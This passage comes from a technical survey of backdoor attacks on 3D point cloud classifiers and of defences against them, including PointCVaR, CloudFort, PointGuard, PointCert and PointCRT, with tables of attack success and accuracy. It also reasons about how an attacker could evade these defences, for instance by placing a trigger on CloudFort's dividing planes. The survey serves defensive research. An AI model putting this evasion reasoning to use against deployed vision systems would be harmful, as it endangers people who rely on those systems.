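| None | 4.1% | 39.2% | 10.0% | 34.7% |
| Random sampling | 4.1% | 36.8% | 10.0% | 33.0% |
| Radius filter | 4.1% | 35.3% | 10.0% | 34.5% |
| SOR | 4.1% | 37.3% | 10.0% | 34.6% |
| PointCleanNet | 4.1% | 38.1% | 15.6% | 36.4% |
| PointCVaR, one step | 4.7% | 39.6% | 10.0% | 37.2% |
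| PointCVaR, 20 steps | 85.7% | 78.3% | 88.9% | 75.4% |

The repeated 4.1% probably means that the attack succeeded every time. If the target class has 100 of the 2,468 test objects, a model that assigns every object to that class is right 4.1% of the time. The clean-label attack is weaker, so more than a third of the objects were classified correctly even without a defence.

The radius filter had the settings from the earlier chair example, r = 0.1 and m = 4, which spare a tight ball.

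The results look quite different on other architectures. The next table covers the poison-label attack on DGCNN and two newer networks, PCT and GDANet. Both newer networks use attention, which computes each point's features as a weighted mix of other points' features.

| Model and dataset | None | 20 steps | One step | Random sampling | SOR | Radius filter | PointCleanNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
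| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 4.1% | 88.6% | 83.7% | 61.4% | 14.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| PCT, ModelNet40 | 4.1% | 87.7% | 83.6% | 80.7% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 52.8% |
| GDANet, ModelNet40 | 4.1% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 78.5% | 37.3% | 8.8% | 31.1% |
| DGCNN, ShapeNet | 10.0% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 88.3% | 34.8% | 10.0% | 34.4% |
| PCT, ShapeNet | 10.0% | 96.1% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 87.0% | 58.1% | 88.7% |
| GDANet, ShapeNet | 10.0% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 73.1% | 16.5% | 93.6% |

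One step works nearly as well as twenty here. Random sampling restores most of the accuracy, although it didn't help on PointNet. Li and colleagues included the random-sampling figures in the 2023 preprint but left them out of the AAAI version.

This is probably because PointNet computes each point's features separately, so a trigger point that survives the deletions has much the same effect as before. The other three networks compute features from groups of neighbouring points. Deleting some of the sphere's points changes the neighbours of every point left in it, so these networks may no longer recognise the trigger.

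That would make the PointNet result the best evidence for PointCVaR, because on the other networks even random deletions disrupt the backdoor. It also suggests that these particular backdoors were fragile. When IRBA's training included random sampling, the ball trigger lost none of its effect. An attacker who controls the training could do the same, and it isn't clear how well one-step removal would then work.

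PointCVaR also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. At the chosen settings, clean accuracy on ModelNet40 was 85% with twenty steps and 88.5% with one. The method doesn't test whether a trigger is present, so it deletes the full number of points from every cloud. In a clean cloud, all of the deleted points belong to the object, and they are the ones that matter most for recognising it. Accuracy on triggered clouds was similar (85.7%), perhaps because many of the deleted points came from the sphere.

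The share of points to delete is a compromise between accuracy on clean clouds and accuracy on noisy ones. Li and colleagues plotted both against this share and report that they could always find a suitable value. An operator who faces an unknown trigger can't plot the curve for noisy clouds, but the same settings worked on both datasets and all four architectures. They would presumably fail against a much larger ball, since PointNet may respond to the few trigger points that remain after 60 deletions.

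The running time is modest. One step takes about as long as SOR, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### The disagreement with CloudFort

*CloudFort*, the 2024 paper on a defence that compares predictions for incomplete copies of a cloud, describes PointCVaR as effective against random and adversarial noise but of limited use against backdoor triggers. It reports no experiment to support this, as its tests cover only the CloudFort defence against PCBA's cluster trigger.

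Li and colleagues' results for the twenty-step version show the opposite. On PointNet and ModelNet40, it reached 85.7% against the poison-label sphere and between 62.8% and 85.3% against four adversarial attacks that add points. CloudFort's description fits the one-step version on PointNet, which reached 88.7% against one of those adversarial attacks and 4.7% against the backdoor. The claim may come from this result, but CloudFort doesn't explain it.

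For a small sphere at a fixed position, the evidence favours PointCVaR. PCBA is harder to judge. Its 32 trigger points would fit within the 50 to 60 deletions, and they should have a high risk because the model depends on them. But models attacked with PCBA train on random halves of each cloud, which teaches them to respond to an incomplete trigger, so PointCVaR would have to find nearly all of the points. This would be fairly easy to test, since Li and colleagues have released their code together with clean and backdoored PointNet and DGCNN models.

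### Triggers that move the whole shape

PointCVaR assumes that a noisy cloud consists of points from the clean object plus a set of extra points. A transformation trigger violates this assumption. If IRBA has bent a chair, every point on it is slightly out of place, and after the riskiest 5% are deleted, the remaining 95% still form a bent chair. The neighbours of a deleted point have moved in nearly the same way, so they can have the same effect on the classifier. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because the trigger isn't confined to a small group of points that could eventually be removed.

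More local triggers are also too large to remove this way. In SPBA, Feng and colleagues alter 16 patches of 32 points each, or up to 512 points in a cloud of 1,024. SRBA, the attack on intensity values, can work with 200 altered points, so deleting 60 of them would leave 140.

Some evidence goes against this argument. Li and colleagues also tried the one-step version on adversarial attacks that move existing points, using a PointNet trained on mixtures of different objects (PointCutMix). Against an attack that shifts points while preserving the shape, accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 2.3% to 80.3%, so deleting points can undo the effect of displacements. But adversarial displacements are more fragile than a trigger the network has learned, so this recovery may not carry over to backdoors.

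A trigger spread over the whole cloud can survive deletions well. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) presents a newer attack whose trigger rearranges an object's points so they are spaced more evenly over the surface. After random sampling deleted some of the points, the attack still succeeded in 95.6% of cases on DGCNN and 98.5% on PointNet++. This is only indirect evidence about PointCVaR, because its deletions are more precise than random ones. The paper's supplementary tests cover several other defences but not PointCVaR.

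Later comparisons that do include PointCVaR concern adversarial attacks. *Segments-aware universal adversarial perturbations purification on 3D point cloud classifiers* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied a fixed group of added points that fools a clean model on almost any object. Its defence uses the same gradient scores as PointCVaR but groups neighbouring points into segments. It copies each suspicious segment onto clean clouds and deletes the segment if those clouds are then misclassified too. This defence beat PointCVaR in most cases, but PointCVaR did better with PointNet++ on ShapeNet and with another network, PointConv, on ModelNet40.

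Two of the attacks in that comparison, PointPBA-I and PointCBA, have the same names as PointBA's ball triggers, but the paper describes them as attacks on an already trained model, with no poisoned training data. The attacks added 102 points by default. If the comparison used PointCVaR's published settings, PointCVaR couldn't have deleted all of those points.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PWAVEP* that deleting suspicious points damages the shape, especially when an attack has made slight changes across the surface and left no obvious outliers. This criticism is more directly relevant to transformation triggers. PWAVEP deletes only the most suspicious points and smooths a larger group of moderately suspicious ones. It raised accuracy under adversarial attack from near 0% to as much as 97%, and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by about one percentage point.

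PWAVEP's smoothing targets fine, rapidly varying displacements, where the team found most of the adversarial noise. IRBA's bending varies slowly across the object, so the smoothing would probably preserve it. None of these studies reports testing PointCVaR on a model with a planted transformation trigger, so the argument that it would fail against such triggers is still based on how the method works.

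## Voting over incomplete copies of the shape (CloudFort and PointGuard)

A voting defence classifies many incomplete copies of the point cloud and combines the predictions, whereas PointCVaR deletes suspicious points and relies on a single prediction. If the trigger is small, some copies will lack it, so the defender doesn't have to find it. CloudFort makes each copy by cutting away a different region, and PointGuard by keeping a few random points. Both need only the model's predicted labels.

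### How CloudFort recovers the true label

Wenhao Lan and colleagues released *CloudFort* in 2024, and the journal *IET Computer Vision* published it in 2025. They assume the defender has no training data, no clean samples and no way to retrain the model.

Three perpendicular planes divide the space around the object into eight regions, or octants. CloudFort makes eight copies of the object, each missing the points in a different octant. It then rotates the planes by 45° about the x-axis to make eight more copies, and does the same for the y-axis and the z-axis. The model classifies all 32 copies.

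Suppose a ball next to a chair makes the model predict "toilet", and in each orientation the whole ball lies in one octant. The model then labels the seven copies that still contain the ball "toilet" and the eighth copy "chair". Over four orientations, "toilet" gets 28 votes and "chair" gets 4.

A majority vote would return the attacker's class. CloudFort instead chooses the label whose vote count c(y) is closest to 4:

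y* = argmin |c(y) − 4|

"Toilet" is 24 votes away from 4 and "chair" is 0 away, so the answer is "chair".

This rule makes sense only if there is a trigger, so CloudFort checks for one first. It counts the orientations in which the eight copies received at least two different labels (γ) and counts the different labels among all 32 copies (δ).

| Orientations with mixed labels (γ) | Different labels overall (δ) | Decision |
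|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | any number | no trigger |
| 3 | up to 3 | trigger |
| 3 | 4 or more | no trigger |
| 4 | up to 4 | trigger |
| 4 | 5 or more | no trigger |

The ideal triggered chair has γ = 4 and δ = 2. A higher δ suggests that removing octants has damaged the object itself, since damage tends to produce a variety of wrong labels. When CloudFort finds no trigger, it returns the model's prediction for the complete cloud.

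An ordinary chair can produce the same pattern of votes as a triggered one. If the model mistakes the chair for a stool whenever part of its back is missing, the votes may again be 28 to 4, and CloudFort changes the correct answer, "chair", to "stool". Such false alarms are the main way the method can lose accuracy on clean shapes.

### Results against PCBA

Lan's team tested CloudFort on ModelNet40 against one attack, PCBA, with a trigger of 32 random points on a sphere. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes at random. In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate with CloudFort in place, and the second is the share of triggered objects given their true label.

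| Source → target | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop → chair | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 5% / 95% |
| Cone → lamp | 5% / 80% | 5% / 85% | 1% / 80% |
| Chair → toilet | 14% / 79% | 1% / 93% | 5% / 75% |
| Keyboard → stairs | 0% / 95% | 0% / 100% | 5% / 95% |
| Bed → glass box | 9% / 82% | 4% / 93% | 9% / 84% |
| Bottle → car | 0% / 95% | 0% / 97% | 3% / 95% |
| Car → plant | 94% / 2% | 76% / 24% | 63% / 12% |
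| Person → car | 10% / 75% | 5% / 85% | 0% / 80% |

PCBA succeeds more than 87% of the time on these architectures without a defence, so CloudFort worked well for seven of the eight pairs. With CloudFort, clean accuracy averaged 81.1% on PointNet, 84.3% on PointNet++ and 79.9% on DGCNN. *CloudFort* describes this as no significant loss, but the backdoored PointNets in Xiang's experiments had a clean accuracy of about 88.6%. If Lan's models were similar, the defence lowered PointNet's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

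The three rotated sets of planes mostly protect clean accuracy. The team tested a simplified version, with only the unrotated planes and a simpler voting rule, on the seven pairs where the defence had worked. Average clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4 points, depending on the architecture. The attack success rate rose from 4% to about 8% on DGCNN, stayed the same on PointNet++ and fell slightly on PointNet.

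### Why the car-to-plant attack got through

Lan's team attribute the failure to the network having similar features for cars and plants. They plotted the features of both classes in two dimensions, and one car appeared among the plants. They then built two more attacks on cars, with flower pot and bathtub as the target classes. Neither of these classes overlapped with cars in the plots, and CloudFort reduced the attacks' success on PointNet to 6% and 18%.

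One misplaced car is weak evidence for a 94% failure rate. The comparison also changes both the class pair and the trigger position, because PCBA computes a new position for every pair. The position could strongly affect CloudFort's performance, but the paper doesn't report it.

If a dividing plane cuts through the ball, removing either octant leaves about half of the trigger. That is probably enough to activate the backdoor in a model attacked with PCBA, in which case all eight copies get the target label. If this happens in one orientation, the votes become 29 to 3, γ is 3, and CloudFort still picks the true label. If it happens in two, γ drops to 2 and CloudFort returns the attacker's class.

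The orientations share some of their planes, which makes this more likely. Turning the planes about the x-axis leaves the plane x = 0 in place, so a ball on that plane is split in both the first and second orientations. A ball on one of the axes, for example straight above the object's centre, straddles a plane in all four. An attacker who knows the defence could put the trigger there, although this might rule out the best position for PCBA's trigger. Two balls in different octants should also work, because no copy would lose both. Shan's STONE attack already has a two-sphere version.

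These weaknesses follow from the geometry, and Lan's team didn't test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it. The method also relies on dividing a single, centred object into octants, so it doesn't carry over directly to detecting many objects in a street scene.

### PointGuard and its proof

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses a true majority vote. It draws k points at random from the cloud, classifies this subsample, repeats the process thousands of times and returns the most frequent label. Liu, Jia and Gong built it against adversarial attacks on clean models and didn't test it on backdoors.

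The default is k = 16, which is tiny, but it gives a good chance of missing a trigger. If an attacker adds 32 points to a cloud of 1,024, the chance that 16 points drawn from the resulting 1,056 miss all of them is

(1024/1056) × (1023/1055) × … × (1009/1041) ≈ 0.61

So 61% of the subsamples contain only points from the object. The other 39% contain at least one trigger point, and the proof assumes the worst case, in which the model assigns all of them to the attacker's class.

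Let p₁ be the share of votes that the winning label gets on the unaltered cloud, and p₂ the share of the runner-up. For n original points, adding r points can't change PointGuard's answer if

C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1 < p₁ − p₂

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. For the example, the left side is 0.64. If a chair gets 85% of the votes and "toilet" 10%, the lead is 0.75 and the guarantee holds. After the attack, "chair" still has at least 0.61 × 85% = 52%, and "toilet" has at most 0.61 × 10% + 39% = 45%. With shares of 75% and 15%, the lead is 0.60 and the guarantee fails.

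The certified perturbation size is the largest number of points for which the guarantee holds. Liu and colleagues prove that finding a larger one requires an assumption about the classifier. With k = 16 and 1,024 points, the certified size can't exceed about 45 added points, even if all the subsamples agree.

PointGuard estimates p₁ and p₂ from 10,000 subsamples, so its certificate can be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.01% at the default settings. PointGuard abstains when the top two labels are too close to separate.

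### What the guarantee means for a backdoored model

The theorem holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor. If PointGuard labels an untriggered chair "chair" and certifies that label against at least 32 added points, no trigger of up to 32 added points can change the label, wherever the attacker puts them. This holds however strongly the model has learned the trigger, because the proof assumes the attacker controls the model's label for every subsample that contains an added point.

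But the guarantee is only that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If the model mistakes the untriggered chair for a toilet, PointGuard can certify "toilet".

An operator also sees only the cloud that arrives, which may already contain the trigger. They can still use the proof in reverse to check whether deleting 32 points could change the answer. To rule this out for a cloud of 1,056 points, the winning label needs a lead of more than 39 percentage points. It would then stay ahead after every subsample with trigger points was removed, even if all of them had voted for it. If the lead is smaller, the operator can't tell from this check whether a trigger affected the result.

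The guarantee is useful only if the model can recognise objects from 16 points. PointGuard found that a model trained on complete clouds does this poorly, so it trains on subsamples as well. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can't retrain it this way and will get weaker certificates, or none. If a victim trains on subsamples of poisoned data, 61% of those from a poisoned chair will show an ordinary chair with the label "toilet". A few of these mislabelled subsamples probably do little harm, but if they make up 5% or 10% of the training set, they could reduce the voting leads that the certificates depend on.

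*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) defines certified defences against poisoning as those that guarantee the prediction for a triggered input stays the same as long as the attacker has poisoned no more than a certain number of training samples. This guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the trigger.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) achieves this by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one model on each and letting the models vote, so that each poisoned sample can affect only one vote. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it tolerated more than 500 added or removed training images for at least half of the test images. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, it tolerated only nine. By comparison, PCBA needed 15 poisoned clouds. These results are for images, and whether such a defence would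 work on ModelNet40 is an open question.

### The cost in clean accuracy

On ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, PointGuard correctly classified 69.7% of the test objects with a guarantee against 30 modified points. An attack that modified 30 points reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%.

*CloudFort* criticises PointGuard for an unacceptable loss of accuracy on normal inputs but gives no measurement. Liu and colleagues report that PointGuard is only slightly less accurate than an undefended model when there is no attack. In their tests, PointGuard certified 73.4% of the objects against the deletion of 50 points. An object counts as certified only if its label is correct, so accuracy on normal inputs must be at least 73.4%. PointNet usually reaches about 88%, so the loss is at most about 15 percentage points.

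A smaller k makes each subsample more likely to miss the trigger but harder to recognise. PointGuard also runs far more classifications per cloud than CloudFort (10,000 versus 32), though each of PointGuard's uses only 16 points.

### PointCert and the density of the cloud

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the randomness. It computes a hash from each point's coordinates and any extra values. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The hash assigns the point to one of m groups, and the model classifies each group separately. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, but modifying a point can affect two, because its new values may move it to another group.

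If the winning label has M₁ votes and the runner-up M₂, the answer can't change as long as the number of altered points is at most

t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂) / 2τ⌋

where τ is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for modified ones. (When the runner-up would win a tie, it counts as having one extra vote.) With 400 groups, of which 300 vote "chair" and 60 "toilet", PointCert tolerates 120 added points or 60 modified ones. Unlike PointGuard's, this certificate is always correct.

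PointCert correctly classified 79% of the ModelNet40 test objects with a guarantee against 50 altered points. PointGuard scored 0%, but the comparison set its subsample size, k, to 256 points to give both methods similar clean accuracy. The clouds had 10,000 points, and only about 27% of subsamples that large contain none of the 50 altered points, so PointGuard couldn't have certified any object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PointGuard can tolerate more altered points with a very small k, but its clean accuracy is then much lower.

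PointCert relies on dense clouds. With 10,000 points and 400 groups, each group has about 25 points. In a cloud of 1,024 points, there would be only about 41 groups of that size, and a 32-point trigger could reach 32 of them. A denser scan may not solve this, because it also puts more points on a real ball. A ball that makes up 3% of a 1,056-point cloud would have about 300 points in a cloud of 10,000, but 400 groups can certify at most 200 added points. The guarantee is therefore more useful against an attacker who inserts a fixed number of points into a file than against one who uses a real object.

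PointCert also considers a customer who gets the model from an outside provider and can't retrain it. The customer instead trains a second network that completes each small group of points into a whole shape before the model classifies it. Completion improved the certificates, but they were still worse than when the provider had trained the model on small groups. The experiments assume an honest provider, although the theorem would also hold for a backdoored model.

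*Provable Defense Against Clustering Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, a 2022 workshop paper by Denipitiyage, Ajanthan and colleagues, avoids the density problem by dividing space into small cubes and sampling 16 of the occupied cubes instead of 16 points. The guarantee depends on how many cubes the attacker reaches, not on how many points they add. A ball 0.08 wide touches at most eight cubes of side 0.1. If the object and ball together occupy 300 cubes, 64% of the 16-cube samples miss the ball, whether it has 32 points or 500.

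Of these methods, this one seems the best match for a ball trigger. Against a large adversarial ball on ModelNet40, its accuracy levelled off at 75%, compared with 45% for PointGuard. However, Denipitiyage and colleagues tested no backdoors, and they report only accuracy under particular attacks, not how many objects they could certify.

### Rotations and whole-shape deformations

All of these defences rely on the trigger taking up a small part of the cloud. A 10° rotation moves nearly every point, so every incomplete copy is rotated too. In CloudFort, all 32 copies would probably get the target label, γ would be 0, and the method would report no trigger. IRBA's bending should have the same effect.

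The point-based certificates don't apply either. With 400 groups, PointCert can certify predictions against at most 100 modified points, and both SRBA and SPBA can alter more. If half the points in a cloud have moved, the chance that a PointGuard subsample of 16 points contains none of them is less than 1 in 65,000.

This is an inference from how the methods work, because none of these papers tests a voting defence on a transformation backdoor. The closest experiment supports it. Gao and colleagues trained on random subsets of the points, and the rotation and IRBA triggers still worked. However, those subsets were probably much larger than 16 points. A slight bend may not be visible in 16 points, and a network trained on such small samples might never learn it. PointGuard could therefore weaken IRBA in practice, but it can't guarantee that it will.

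Two other certified methods do cover changes to the whole shape. Zhou, Wang and Chen presented FreqCert at the AAAI conference in 2026, in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*. It describes the shape as a combination of coarse and fine patterns, groups the points by the pattern they contribute to most, and takes a majority vote over 32 overlapping groups. The certificate limits the total displacement, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared movements. (The paper first defines the limit for each point separately, but its theorems use the total.)

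On ModelNet40, FreqCert's certificates covered total displacements up to about 0.12. If 1,024 points lie half a unit from the axis, a 10° turn moves each by 0.087, for a total of 2.8, so FreqCert's limit would be equivalent to a turn of less than half a degree. IRBA probably exceeds the limit too, since Gao's team measured a Chamfer distance four times as large for IRBA as for the 10° rotation on ModelNet40, though the two were about equal on ShapeNetPart.

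*3DeformRS* (2022) certifies predictions against specific deformations, including rotation, shearing, tapering and twisting. This makes it more useful against rotation triggers, but IRBA combines many local changes and doesn't fit any of these types. The certificate also can't remove a backdoor. If a 10° turn changes the model's prediction for a chair, no valid certificate for that chair can extend to 10°. A certificate that covers only small rotations might serve as a warning, but a clean model trained only on upright, aligned objects could have the same limit.

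## Flagging triggered inputs by how they respond to corruption (PointCRT)

Voting defences classify altered copies of an input to find a better label for it, but a detector can use similar copies to decide whether to trust the input. If a model still labels a chair "toilet" when the chair is damaged beyond recognition, something other than the chair is probably causing that label. The operator can then reject the input and knows that someone may be attacking the system. Researchers first built such detectors for images.

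### Three image detectors and their equivalents on points

STRIP, from 2019, blends the incoming image with a series of clean ones, so that each blend looks like a double exposure. The predictions for an ordinary image become uncertain and vary from blend to blend. With a strong trigger, the model tends to predict the target class every time. STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

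where the sum runs over the probabilities the model gives to each class. If it gives four classes 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits, and if it is certain of one class, the entropy is 0. STRIP flags inputs whose blends have unusually low entropy. It needs the model's probabilities and some clean images.

The nearest equivalent of image blending for point clouds is to merge two clouds and sample the result back to the usual size. Blending images averages every pixel, so the trigger fades along with everything else, whereas the points that remain after merging and sampling keep their original positions. If a cloud with a 20-point ball as its trigger is merged with a clean cloud of the same size and half the points are kept, about ten ball points remain, which is often enough to activate the backdoor. A trigger that bends or rotates the object probably works less well after merging, because the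 other object's points supply some of the maxima in max-pooling.

Ning and colleagues tested STRIP on backdoored PointNets. STRIP separated objects with the ball trigger from clean ones, but for SRBA, their attack on intensity values and surface directions, triggered and clean objects had almost identical entropy distributions. They explain that merging disrupts SRBA's trigger but not the ball, so the predictions for an SRBA object vary like those for a clean one.

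STRIP also fails when the trigger works only in combination with the original object. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces such an attack on images, SSDT. Its trigger affects only one source class, differs for every image and doesn't work when copied to another image. STRIP flagged at most 0.5% of the triggered images, compared with about 5% of the clean ones. SSDT's training includes triggered images of other classes with correct labels, which teach the model to ignore the trigger in those classes. PCBA, the cluster attack on point clouds, also targets a single source class, but its training has no such examples, so its cluster may still dominate a merged cloud.

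SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and checks how often the predicted label stays the same. Values above the maximum are cut off, which washes out the image. The label tends to change if the image is clean but not if it contains a trigger.

The obvious equivalent of SCALE-UP for points is to multiply the coordinates, but this only enlarges the object. If the software rescales every object to a standard size before classification, the enlargement disappears, all the labels stay the same and every input looks triggered. Without that step, a factor of 3 moves a ball at −0.9 on each axis to −2.7, far from its position in the training data. Coordinates also have no maximum, so the gradual loss of detail that SCALE-UP relies on never happens. Multiplying the intensity values would be closer to SCALE-UP, but could only help against feature triggers.

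TeCo, also from 2023, applies many kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at increasing severity. For each kind, it records the severity at which the predicted label changes. A clean image's label tends to change at a similar severity for most corruptions, whereas a triggered image's label may stay the same under some and change at low severity under others. TeCo therefore flags images whose recorded severities vary a lot, using only the predicted labels.

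This method is the easiest to transfer, since point clouds have their own corruptions. But its assumption that clean inputs respond similarly to different corruptions may not hold for them. Bian and colleagues simulated two kinds of scanner on ModelNet10 with a DGCNN. Resampling the surface evenly, as a handheld scanner might, lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 85%. Keeping only ten horizontal layers of points, roughly as a LiDAR would, lowered it to 41.5%. If clean point clouds respond so differently to different corruptions, variation alone is a poor sign of a trigger.

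### How PointCRT works

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe *PointCRT* as the first test-time detector of triggered point clouds that assumes nothing about the trigger. It shares several authors with TeCo and keeps TeCo's procedure, but replaces the measure of variation with a trained classifier.

The corruptions come from ModelNet40-C, a test set for measuring how well ordinary models cope with damaged data. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Five types change the density of the points, for example by cutting out patches or hiding the far side of the object. Five add noise, and five transform the shape by rotating, shearing or bending it.

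For each of 15 corruptions, PointCRT finds the lowest severity at which the model's label differs from its label for the original input. The results form a vector called the corruption robustness score. With five severity levels per corruption, this takes up to 75 classifications of corrupted copies, compared with 32 for CloudFort and 10,000 for PointGuard. PointCRT needs only the model's labels, so it can treat the model as a black box.

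The invented example below uses five of the corruptions. A 6 means that the label never changed.

| Input | Jitter | Missing patches | Background points | Rotation | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean chair | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chair with a ball, labelled "toilet" | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Chair turned by 10°, labelled "toilet" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The chair with the ball keeps its label much longer than the clean chair under most corruptions. Rotation is an exception because it moves the ball away from its usual position. TeCo's measure would not separate the two chairs, since the standard deviation is 1.0 for the clean chair and 0.8 for the chair with the ball. A classifier given all five numbers can separate them easily. The turned chair is harder to detect because its vector is close to the clean chair's, and some other clean object may well produce the same numbers.

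Hu and colleagues justify the method by observing that clean samples respond to corruption in much the same way across different backdoored models. This is a weaker assumption than TeCo's, which is that clean samples withstand every corruption equally well.

### Clean samples and known triggers

The classifier in the team's code is XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It learns from labelled examples, so the defender needs vectors from both clean and triggered clouds. *CloudFort* notes that a defender who has only a poisoned dataset and no clean reference samples can't use PointCRT.

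The source of the triggered examples is less clear. In Bian's test, the defender knows how the attacker makes the trigger and applies it to a set of clean objects. That is a strong assumption for a method meant to work without knowledge of the trigger. The published code first generates triggered samples and trains a backdoored model, then runs the detector. Defenders could perhaps do the same with a trigger of their own and use the resulting classifier on a suspect model. If clean vectors are similar across models, the classifier would at least recognise the clean inputs. Whether it would recognise an unfamiliar trigger depends on how closely that trigger's vectors resemble those it was trained on.

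Bian and colleagues tested how a wrong guess about the trigger affects a simpler detector, which uses a standard description of local surface angles (FPFH) and never queries the suspect model. They trained it on ten clean objects and ten triggered ones. When the training trigger was iBA, their reconstruction attack, the detector recognised iBA objects with an F1 score of 0.902. F1 combines the share of triggered inputs that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. When the training trigger was IRBA, the local deformation, F1 on iBA objects fell to 0.761.

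### Detection results

*PointCRT* reports an average F1 above 0.864 and an average AUC above 0.934. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper also finds that the image detectors are ineffective on point clouds, and reports an improvement of 18% to 28% on ModelNet40, apparently over those detectors. If this figure refers to the AUC, the image detectors scored roughly 0.65 to 0.8, which is too unreliable for most uses.

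Two later attack papers tested PointCRT on their own triggers and older ones. Bian's team used a DGCNN on ModelNet10. Feng and colleagues tested PointCRT against their patch-based attack, SPBA, and against IBAPC, a 2024 attack that slightly displaces points across the whole shape. Each table cell gives F1, then AUC.

| Trigger | Bian and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.972 / 0.997 | 0.959 / 0.975 |
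| IRBA | 0.899 / 0.960 | 0.940 / 0.958 |
| IBAPC | not tested | 0.928 / 0.929 |
| SPBA | not tested | 0.878 / 0.879 |
| iBA | 0.804 / 0.877 | not tested |
| 10° rotation | 0.721 / 0.760 | 0.729 / 0.778 |

The two teams' results agree closely on the triggers they both tested. The most notable result is that PointCRT detects IRBA well, because filters and voting are poorly suited to that attack. PointCRT doesn't need to find or undo the deformation.

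The F1 scores for rotation are worse than they look, because a detector that flags every input would score 0.667 if half the test inputs carried a trigger. Bian's defender makes a triggered copy of each clean object, which suggests an even split, but the paper doesn't give the proportions for the final test.

An even split would also make the better scores look more useful than they are in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which gives an F1 of 0.9 on an even split. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, the operator gets about 100 false alarms for every correct one. PointCRT could still help choose which inputs to send to a slower check, but a robot that rejected a tenth of its inputs would be hard to operate.

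PointCRT did worse on iBA than the surface-angle detector, which reached 0.902 on the same dataset with only 20 training samples. The gap is approximate because the tests may have used different objects, but it suggests that iBA leaves clearer traces in the shape than in the model's response to corruption, at least for a defender who knows which traces to look for.

### When the trigger is fragile

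STRIP and PointCRT both work best when the trigger survives corruption that makes the object unrecognisable. A fragile trigger stops working soon after the corruption begins, so the predicted label changes early. STRIP misses such triggers because it only flags unusually stable predictions. PointCRT's classifier could learn to flag unusually early changes as well, but the label also changes early for clean objects that the model barely recognises, such as a chair that looks a lot like a stool. The hardest trigger to detect would be about as robust as the features of an ordinary object.

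The 10° rotation seems to come close to this. A small random turn can cancel it, and under other kinds of damage a turned chair behaves much like an upright one. Bian and colleagues instead argue that subtler triggers are harder for PointCRT to detect. Detection improved when they made the rotation stronger and got worse when they made iBA weaker. But subtlety can't be the whole explanation, because in Feng's experiments the rotation changed the clouds 3.5 to 5 times as much as IBAPC or SPBA did, measured by Chamfer distance, and was still the hardest of the five triggers to detect.

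PointCRT is weakest against the rotation trigger, but rotation augmentation removes that trigger, so a defender can cover this case by using both. In general, a trigger that breaks under mild corruption is also likely to break under augmentation or in a new scan, which makes it less useful to the attacker.

PointCRT should, by contrast, be able to detect SRBA. Its corruptions are geometric, like the operations that SRBA survived during training, so an SRBA object should keep the target label while the predicted labels of clean objects change. PointCRT uses this difference to detect triggered inputs. Corruptions that add points could weaken the effect, since the new points need intensity values too. Ning and colleagues describe PointCRT's premise but don't report testing PointCRT against their attack. *Affinity Backdoor Attacks in Point Clouds* (Gao, Xia and Pan, 2025) presents another attack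 designed to survive corruption, which could make it easier to detect for the same reason.

A trigger can also be fragile under one corruption and robust under another. In Bian's scanner simulation, iBA's success rate fell from 99.5% to 66.1% after even resampling, while clean accuracy fell by only nine points. After the LiDAR-like sampling, iBA still succeeded 89.9% of the time, although the model misclassified more than half of the clean objects. Some of that success may be accidental, if the model assigns many badly damaged objects to the target class regardless of the trigger. Even so, the contrast supports recording the response to each corruption separately. To evade PointCRT completely, an attacker would have to make triggered objects respond like clean ones under all 15 corruptions.

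### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which points influenced a prediction most, so it could reveal a trigger without corrupting the input. PointCVaR uses similar information to delete points automatically, whereas researchers studying attacks mostly plot the map and look for a suspicious cluster.

One common method computes how the model's error would change if each point moved towards the centre of the object. Another, 3D Grad-CAM, works with the features inside the network. Let Aⱼₖ be feature k of point j, and y the score of the predicted class. The method computes

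wₖ = Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aⱼₖ

sⱼ = max(0, Σₖ wₖAⱼₖ)

where wₖ measures how strongly feature k supports the class and sⱼ is the importance of point j.

Three teams compared such maps for different triggers, and all of them found the ball easily:

| Team | Method | Trigger the map didn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | moving points, top 2% marked | iBA |
| Bian and colleagues | 3D Grad-CAM | iBA, 10° rotation |
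| Ning and colleagues | 3D Grad-CAM | SRBA |
| Feng and colleagues | saliency map, top 40 points marked | SPBA |

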